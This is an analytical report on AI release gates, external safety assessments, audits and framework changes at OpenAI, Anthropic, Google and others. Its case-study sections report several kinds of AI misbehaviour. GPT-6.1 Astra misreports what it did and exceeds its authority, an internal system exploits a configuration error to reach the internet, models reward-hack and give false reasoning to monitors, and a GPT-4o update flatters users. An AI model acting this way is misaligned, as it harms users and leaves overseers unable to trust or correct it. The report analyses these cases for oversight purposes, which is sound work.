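Wiblin concedes that Anthropic has reason to fear giving this administration much discretion, because some officials have been openly hostile to the company. He proposes leaving the power to stop a model with the states, or at least letting state attorneys general petition the same court. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the pre-emption language, but Wiblin says it has so far offered only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate the existence of kill switches.

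None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the state duties still apply. The most important of these for a release gate is the rule that makes a company answerable for departing from its own framework. If Congress displaced that rule without replacing it, following a framework would again be voluntary.

### What companies disclose by choice

System cards were voluntary before any of these laws and still contain more than the laws require, but company employees write them. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches and drafted much of its current framework. He resigned in October 2026, and in an essay that thezvi quotes, he argues that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough. He blames culture more than missing rules. Readers of the reports had no way of knowing his opinion of the process behind them.

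Anthropic's Risk Reports cover more ground because they address all of its deployed models together. They grew partly out of the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and admitted that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging Anthropic's work, as it had promised to do for every clearly stronger model. Outsiders can examine and dispute the reasoning in such a report, which they can't do when a developer only states that the model fell short of the threshold.

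When Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers assess an argument the company has already written. If Anthropic left out a disagreement among its staff, the reviewers might not know to ask about it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. A company that ignored it would risk some embarrassment but would not be fined. OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

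### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testers used to work mainly on the model itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, from November 2025, describes giving them early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's raw reasoning. They could test the model's behavior but learned little about how the company used the results.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations.

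| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI selects the employees they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
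| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is far more than OpenAI offered before. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The three had at most 18 working days between them, compared with about 500 for Apollo's team if all six members worked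 full-time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the fullest published terms. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee that oversees them. The committee also receives the unredacted report.

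That last term gives the committee a source of information that OpenAI's executives don't control, because an outsider who finds a badly designed test can tell the committee directly.

The public learns less than Transluce does, because OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and may disclose that the restrictions affected its conclusions, but it can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about OpenAI's decisions on those models, because they come without a system card.

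### Staff interviews and attestations

OpenAI may also ask Apollo for redactions, though it has agreed not to do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material from the team for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Apollo insisted on the right to explain these conditions in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

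The most unusual rule covers staff interviews. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, but those logs might fall outside the agreed period. Apollo could then ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

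This rule has some justification, because an employee may be mistaken and OpenAI should have a chance to correct errors before publication. A better rule would let Apollo publish an unconfirmed statement, labeled as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's reply.

If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others. But employees who know the most about an override may be especially unwilling to have the company notified.

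### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

So far, OpenAI does not appear to have given the outside assessors the same access as employees. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the company's Slack messages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers also think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

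In its defence, OpenAI says that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the agreements as a pilot. Some limits on access are also sensible. An assessor studying deception in models doesn't need payroll records, and each extra person with access to a model's weights or training code increases the risk that they will be stolen.

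Assessors have a stronger case for seeing Slack messages. Reviewers often express doubts there before anyone writes a formal recommendation, and an executive may apply pressure there too. An assessor who sees only the finished documents can't tell whether the reviewers behind a unanimous recommendation disagreed the day before.

The most important criticism concerning the release gate is thezvi's point that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo and METR will study how models behave, and Transluce will study the tests. OpenAI could cooperate fully with all of them and still overrule its advisory group without any of them finding out. The one planned exception is a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, for which OpenAI intends to provide information on how it uses test results in its release decisions.

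### Auditing the decision as well as the model

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor should verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere in the industry. Harm can come from the surrounding software, the hardware or the way the company makes decisions, as well as from the model itself. The auditor would therefore need governance records and staff interviews in addition to access to the model.

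Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and looks at the whole organisation. A level 4 audit could rule out any significant deception by the company.

They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. They don't consider levels 3 and 4 technically or organisationally feasible yet.

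OpenAI's November agreements seem to fall between the first two levels. The assessors get plenty of non-public information about models and training, which fits level 2, but they see only a narrow part of the company, and OpenAI selects much of what they see. People from Apollo, METR and Transluce contributed to the audit proposal, so they presumably know how far the pilots fall short of it.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes a more limited check, in which an independent reviewer assesses only whether a company is complying with its own framework. The November agreements don't include such a review. It could improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but it would cost money, expose sensitive information to more people and perhaps damage the company's reputation. Its weakness is that it would not assess the framework itself.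 If the framework lets the chief executive overrule safety reviewers, a company could be found fully compliant even after doing so repeatedly.

A reviewer should report how often the company used its discretion, even when it broke no rule. To do this, the reviewer would compare each recommendation with the final decision, check that the reasons were written down before the release, and talk to anyone who disagreed. They would also trace some test results back to the original runs to see whether the summary left out any failures.

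An auditor who samples only a few decisions can easily miss unrecorded exceptions. Suppose a company makes 60 gate decisions in a year, and three involve unrecorded exceptions. An auditor who picks ten decisions at random has a 43% chance of including at least one of them. Picking 30 raises the chance to 88%. A frontier developer makes few enough major release decisions that the auditor could examine all of them and sample only the smaller internal steps.

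The auditor should also draw up its own list of decisions, for example from the system that gives staff access to new models. If the company supplies the list, a model that skipped the gate may be missing from it, and the auditor would not find that model even by checking every listed decision.

### Who audits the auditors

An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between audit work and the industry. They also call for standard contract terms, so that a company can't choose the most lenient auditor, and for a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

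Transluce avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still needs OpenAI's permission for the longer assessment in 2027. Goodfire's position is more awkward. OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned the idea down. thezvi also thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work. That doesn't make the research less useful, but a report from Goodfire would be weaker independent evidence about a disputed release.

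Independence also means that the company can't prepare for the questions. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Similarly, in an audit of decisions, the company should not know in advance which releases the auditor will examine, unless the auditor examines all of them.

Even a good audit goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For instance, a finding about how OpenAI handles releases might lapse when the company publishes its new Preparedness Framework, because the old procedure would no longer apply.

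### Reporting a breach from inside

Employees often know about a departure long before an auditor could. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company that the developer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, keep the person who made a report informed about the investigation, and brief their directors and officers on the reports every quarter.

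These protections cover reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but probably not reports to an outside research organisation. In an embedded assessment, an employee who took a concern to the outside organisation would probably have to rely on whatever the assessment agreement allowed.

Anthropic has had a policy on reporting noncompliance for some time. In October 2024, after the first year of its scaling policy, it published several of its departures from that policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced the specified autonomy tests without first updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the evaluations weren't designed to establish the safety buffer the policy called for.

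Anthropic judged that none of these departures had posed more than a minimal risk, and concluded that it needed better compliance tracking and more flexible rules. The list is a useful precedent, since few companies voluntarily disclose lapses as small as missing a deadline by three days. But Anthropic decided for itself what counted as a departure and how serious each one was. An outside reviewer might have agreed on every point, which would have made the conclusions more reassuring.

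### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

The researchers say OpenAI dismissed all three of them at the same hour, in separate meetings, and gave each a different reason. Wiblin finds those reasons weak and thinks they were probably a pretext. Balesni also says that in the week he left, he saw outside assessors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

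OpenAI says there was a more serious breach of trust, which it has declined to describe. thezvi reports that the stated grounds involved inappropriate sharing of information during outside work on safety. According to Wiblin, The Wall Street Journal later traced the dismissals to an investigation into leaks.

Outsiders don't know what information the researchers shared, who received it or whether a manager had approved. They also don't know whether the leak investigation concerned the work with METR. Any company may dismiss an employee who gives away secrets, and OpenAI may be unable to explain itself fully without revealing more of them or inviting a lawsuit. But it is equally possible that the researchers lost their jobs for being too open with people OpenAI had invited in.

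The dismissals may affect other employees the same way whichever account is true. An OpenAI engineer who wants to tell Apollo about a release that went ahead against advice now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over information sharing, but not which disclosures OpenAI objected to. thezvi expects this to discourage people from speaking. OpenAI could reduce the damage without discussing the case by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an embedded assessor and promising not to punish honest answers that follow it. It could also let the Safety and Security Committee review any dismissal of an employee who has recently worked with outside assessors.

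## How AI companies have decided on particular models

Outsiders have rarely been able to examine companies' internal release decisions, so most public evidence about how companies use their gates comes from individual models. Companies have held back some models and released others to fewer people or with fewer functions. In at least one case, a company released a model despite doubts among some of its testers. In other cases, companies skipped, or allegedly skipped, a step they had promised.

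### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it had regressed in two areas since GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. It was more deceptive, because it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also overstepped its authority by continuing tasks without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

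Each of these faults makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a user asks the model to tidy a shared folder, and it deletes a colleague's files. If the model reports the deletion, the user can restore the files from a backup the same evening, but if it falsely reports that it moved them, nobody may check until the backup has expired.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The training that made it more persistent may also have made it more likely to overstep, so the same update could have improved the product and made it less safe.

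The requirement that the model failed is hard to identify. Jain said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but neither the statement nor the interview gives a figure for that bar. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation.

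The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern dangerous capabilities, but Jain's two complaints are about behaviour. OpenAI may have a separate internal standard for behaviour, or its leaders may have judged the model unfit. Either way, the company could accept a lower standard for the next model without changing its published framework.

It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and the chief executive has the final say under the framework, but Jain attributed the decision to the company as a whole. Barez welcomed the decision but wants independent oversight and a way to find out how companies reach such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI's information did not show how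 likely this model was to cause harm.

### How much the hold cost OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. But in thezvi's paraphrase of a CNBC interview, Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

If Altman is right, the case is weaker evidence that the gate is strong. Customers dislike a model that deletes the wrong files and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that gives a few of them dangerous help, because the company would have to give up revenue to protect people who may not be its customers.

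Still, the hold had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has launched products in the past. It also gave up a more capable model when, in thezvi's view, Anthropic was in a strong position with Opus 5.5.

OpenAI hoped to recover some of the cost by reusing the same base model, the version before the later stages of training, for further reinforcement learning. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Exame reported, 50 days after announcing the hold. The Wall Street Journal had written that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That is accurate for that version, but the product line may be better described as delayed by seven weeks. In its November post, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a system back when it needs more time.

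When a successor model follows quickly, the developer may have fixed the problem or only trained the model to pass the test. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the fault, and that OpenAI needs evidence from beyond those tests. His warning matters more for GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI saw more signs that this model recognised when it was being tested.

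This hold was separate from OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI began the pause after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models. Only the hold is evidence about the release gate, because it was a response to test results before a release rather than to an incident during training.

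### GPT-6 Astra, released with restrictions

A few weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra had passed its deployment gate even though OpenAI concluded that it had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, the model could find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems without human help, and it scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release.

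Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's precautions included isolating the model more strictly, encrypting its checkpoints and monitoring sessions in which it used tools. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, but after it the company also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened its infrastructure, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Free Press Journal puts the resulting delay to the release at several weeks.

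At launch, OpenAI reserved the most dangerous hacking abilities for a small group of trusted security defenders. It released the rest of the model in stages, starting with enterprise customers of its cybersecurity platform, Daybreak. Many subscribers on the expensive Pro plan, who were used to getting new models on launch day, complained. Altman apologised and said he hoped people could use the model over the weekend, and OpenAI later opened it to all paying customers.

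The first stage was apparently so short that staff would have had little time to notice misuse, let alone fix a safeguard. The restriction on hacking abilities matters more because it continued after everyone else had access. The complaints also illustrate the pressure on a staged release, since customers waiting for a model notice how the delay affects them but not any attack it prevents.

### What the evidence for GPT-6 Astra showed

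OpenAI supported the release of GPT-6 Astra with evidence that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond their authorised targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its production safeguards, so the comparison is fair only if GPT-6 Astra did too.

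Flags could have fallen because GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less or because the monitor caught a smaller share of its misbehavior. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80 of them. GPT-6 Astra would receive 40 flags if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught only 40%. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors often read, which gives some support to the second explanation.

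The Hugging Face test result is harder to explain this way, because testers can check whether a model went beyond an authorised target without reading its reasoning. But the model could still have behaved better than usual if it recognised the test. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong essay, argues that OpenAI treated some of the model's apparently better behaviour as good news when it was a warning sign. The essay also doubts OpenAI's claims that the model can't do steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text), but it accepts the Critical finding.

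GPT-6.1 Astra regressed on staying within scope less than a month after OpenAI praised GPT-6 Astra for doing so. The tests may have differed, but the regression is a strong reason to check every new version separately, even if the previous one did well.

### Government talks before two releases

Before the launch, OpenAI also let the US government review GPT-6 Astra under a voluntary scheme that could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. Altman called it a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

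A similar exchange had taken place before the wide release of GPT-5.6. Altman said in an interview that OpenAI made "many changes" during weeks of talks with officials, including the Commerce and Treasury secretaries (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). He didn't say what the changes were. They may have closed a security hole, changed who could use the models, or satisfied a political preference that had little to do with safety. The changes show that officials had influence, but other developers can't learn from them because neither the changes nor the objections behind them were disclosed.

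Under a voluntary scheme, the government can't refuse permission to deploy a model. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim objects that the public depends on a private company "grading its own homework". He accepts that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, but thinks no developer should make the final decision when a mistake could have such severe consequences.

### Gemini 4 Argon, withheld from the public

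Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It said it would give its most powerful model only to a limited group for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program among the model's safeguards.

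Google's published rule ties release to its Critical Capability Levels, and the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching three of them. Google was more confident about AI research, where it found no significant acceleration of the whole process, although models were automating some parts of it with people still involved.

Google reported a weaker finding than OpenAI but restricted its model more. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had definitely crossed its Critical threshold, then sold it to ordinary subscribers with the hacking functions blocked. Google withheld its whole model from the public because of levels the model may only have been approaching.

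This doesn't establish that Google has the stricter gate. The two companies define their levels differently, and a model released publicly with strong classifiers may be safer than one released to selected customers with weak ones. Google may also have had other reasons to start small, such as a shortage of computing power. It would be better to compare what each company required before widening access. Google's restriction worked as a gate if the company set conditions in advance, but was mainly a delay if it simply waited for a convenient launch date.

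### GPT-4o, released despite a warning

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 even though some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. The updated model turned out to flatter its users excessively.

The capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework don't cover flattery, so the testers' doubts were very unlikely to make the model fail under it. OpenAI therefore didn't need an exception to release the update. It only needed someone to decide that the testers' unease was not enough reason to stop it.

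OpenAI's staff raised doubts about both this model and GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company acted on them only the second time. It may have done so because the later doubts came with poor test scores, while the earlier ones rested on impressions. OpenAI may also have become more cautious in the 17 months between the two decisions, especially after the Hugging Face attack. Or it may have considered an agent that exceeds its authority more dangerous than a chatbot that flatters people. All three explanations are plausible. If the first is correct, testers who notice something strange but can't measure it will still struggle to stop a release.

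### Missing steps and missing documents

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its evaluation results. Anyone could see that the document was missing, but not why. xAI might have run every test and published nothing, or it might have skipped some of the tests.

DeepSeek's release of v3.2 in late 2025 raised the same problem more seriously. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the model's system card mentions no safety evaluations before release, although the company may have run some without reporting them. Transformer doesn't identify a promise that DeepSeek broke, so the case differs from Grok 4's and may simply be a release with no gate.

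DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so it could not have withdrawn v3.2 if someone had found a danger later. According to Transformer, v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but Stable Diffusion 1.5, an earlier image generator, shows the risk. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate.

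A missing approval is even harder for outsiders to detect than a missing document. Microsoft, for example, allegedly bypassed the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Users of a new product can't tell whether a private board approved it, so an insider usually has to reveal such a lapse.

Anthropic disclosed its own lapses in 2024, some as minor as finishing a round of evaluations three days late. None seems to have led to a harmful release, and outsiders would probably never have discovered them. A company that reports its smallest lapses can therefore appear less disciplined than one that keeps no records.

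### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. In an essay about leaving, published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that this approach no longer works for such capable systems (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

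According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, Robinson mainly objects to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. This makes a release partly an experiment, and staff can justify letting an imperfect model through because they expect to learn from its faults. Robinson would rather borrow from nuclear plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection and slow planning keep one human error from causing a disaster. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience in aircraft or reactor safety during his three and a half years at OpenAI.

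The essay divided people who know the company. In replies collected by thezvi, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, regrets helping spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon calls the practice a massive success and argues that, if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment.

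In his answer to roon, Brundage does not object to learning from experience what nobody can learn without it. He objects to releasing a model with known flaws when this speeds up the release but not the learning. An approver could apply the same distinction to an exception by asking what staff expect to learn from the release that another month of testing would not teach them. If nobody can name anything, the company is only using learning as an excuse to keep its launch date.

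Robinson is a strong source on OpenAI's procedures because he oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, calls him sober and thoughtful and accepts the core of his critique. Achiam's agreement is stronger evidence than a competitor's or longstanding critic's would be, because he has little to gain from criticising his own employer.

But the essay is weaker evidence about any single release. The passages that thezvi and the news reports quote describe a hurried culture and identify no model that executives approved against a reviewer's advice. Robinson also says stricter methods have only recently become necessary, because the latest systems are far more dangerous than those of even six months earlier. thezvi thinks they were needed long before that. Given his own view, Robinson could have overseen most of those 12 reports without believing that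 the models should have stayed in-house.

The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as replying that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This answers the accusation that the company never stops, but not that it plans too little between launches.

### Doubts about models not yet released

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Some thought researchers could still fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

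The employees gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at earning the reward by cheating, even if this means getting around safety barriers. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, and some produce false reasoning to satisfy the people watching them. Both problems weaken the evidence used in release decisions, because a clean test result is less reliable when the model can deceive its testers.

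One option under discussion was to keep the strongest models for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a milder version, in which companies would offer the models' abilities through business, scientific and mathematical applications but not release the full models to the public. Anthropic doesn't consider internal use safe in itself and replied that it might delay or withhold a model at its own expense, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

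Several employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and had become "out of touch" with the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. This allegation is harder to weigh because the employees are anonymous, and two dozen sources at companies of this size may not represent their colleagues. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* describes a split between ordinary researchers and executives, but the division is not that clear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among 1,386 people at frontier companies who signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Two days before the Axios report, Pachocki argued for limiting the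 most powerful systems until developers could control them reliably.

The report also isn't evidence that either company has overridden its reviewers, because the models were still unreleased and neither company had announced a decision on them. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 a week earlier, but Exame treats that as a separate matter. The report may be most useful later, if one of these companies releases such a model in 2027. Outsiders will then know that some of its staff had serious doubts the previous November, and can ask what evidence changed their minds or who overruled them.

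### Why the public cases are a biased sample

| Case | Outcome | Requirement | Test result or warning | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Held | OpenAI's bar for safety and alignment, with no figure given | Less honest and more likely to overstep than GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's statement and a press interview |
| GPT-6 Astra | Restricted | Safeguards for a Critical model | Critical for cybersecurity | OpenAI's safety documents |
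| GPT-5.6 | Changed before wide release | None known from the voluntary talks with US officials | Not disclosed | Interview with Altman |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted | Google's capability levels | Might be approaching three levels | Google's announcement and report |
| GPT-4o update | Released despite a warning | No matching capability threshold | Testers found it slightly off | OpenAI's account |
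| Grok 4 | Promised step missed | Sharing evaluation results | No model card | Visible absence |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Possibly untested | No promise identified | No safety evaluations reported | Visible absence |
| Anthropic's first year under its policy | Promised steps missed | Testing deadline and specified tests | One round three days late; tests replaced | Anthropic's own review |

The last column helps explain why nobody can use these cases to work out how often companies override their gates. Most became public because a company chose to disclose something or failed to publish an expected document. A company has more reason to publicise a hold than an override. thezvi praised OpenAI for being "loud" about GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI cited its willingness to hold models back when Robinson criticised the company a few days later.

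This can greatly distort the public record. Suppose a company makes 100 release decisions. It holds back ten models, releases ten against its reviewers' advice, and has no dispute over the other 80. If it announces eight of the holds and the public learns of two of the overrides, the public record contains four holds for every override, although the company did both equally often.

If those two overrides became known because the models caused trouble, every override in the public record is one that went badly. The other eight may have been harmless, and some may have been wise. A reader who judged only by the known cases would overestimate how often overrides go wrong and underestimate how often they happen.

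Leaks add a further bias, because employees differ in how willing they are to talk. A company with angry staff and many journalists covering it will have more public cases than a quiet company that behaves the same way. That OpenAI accounts for four of the eight rows in the table is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that it breaks its own rules more often than Google or xAI.

None of these disclosures is a running log of exceptions, and none gives an exception rate. Anthropic's 2024 review comes closest, but it is a retrospective of a single year, and the company chose which departures to list. To calculate a rate, an outsider would need the number of checks passed by exception and the total number of checks, including internal checks that never lead to a product.

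The cases can't establish a trend either. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in 2025 despite its testers' doubts and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. This could mean either that its gate has become stronger or that it has always held back a few models and only recently started to announce it.

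## Tracking changes to the rules themselves

An exception log records only departures from the rules in force at the time. If a developer relaxes a requirement before a model reaches it, the model passes and the log records no exception. Outsiders can still find the change by comparing the dated versions of their frameworks that developers publish.

### Comparing versions clause by clause

The comparison starts by matching each requirement in the old version to its counterpart, if any, in the new one. A change is stricter if some model that would have passed under the old wording would now fail, and looser if some model that would have failed would now pass. If both are true, or the wording is too vague to tell, the change is unclear. The last step is to note which models the company was testing or releasing around the date of the change.

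In May 2025, Anthropic promised to update the public version of its policy "before any changes take effect". Under version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic may publish a new version "prior to or on" its effective date, which can mean no advance notice.

A company's own changelog is a good place to start, but it can't replace comparing versions of the policy. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for its next safety level before training models that had reached the current one, but it dropped this promise in March 2025. The changelog inside the policy document lists the removal. Anthropic's web page of updates lists only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level, so someone who read only that page would miss the removal. The same page links to marked-up comparisons for four versions, but not for the two biggest rewrites, 2.0 and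 3.0.

The table applies these labels to some of the main changes at three companies.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction | Around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Maximum interval between tests goes from three months to six | Looser | Last round of tests was three days late |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | New threshold for speeding up AI research | Stricter | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later |
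| October 2024 | Anthropic | Signs of self-replication lead to more tests, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | Looser | As above |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | No promise to define the next level's tests early | Looser | Claude Opus 4 in May |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter | As above |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion no longer a tracked risk | Looser | o3 and o4-mini the next day |
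| April 2025 | OpenAI | "Sufficiently minimize" replaces a maximum risk score | Unclear | As above |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Looser | Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | New level for harmful manipulation; reviews of some internal deployments | Stricter | Gemini 3 Pro two months later |
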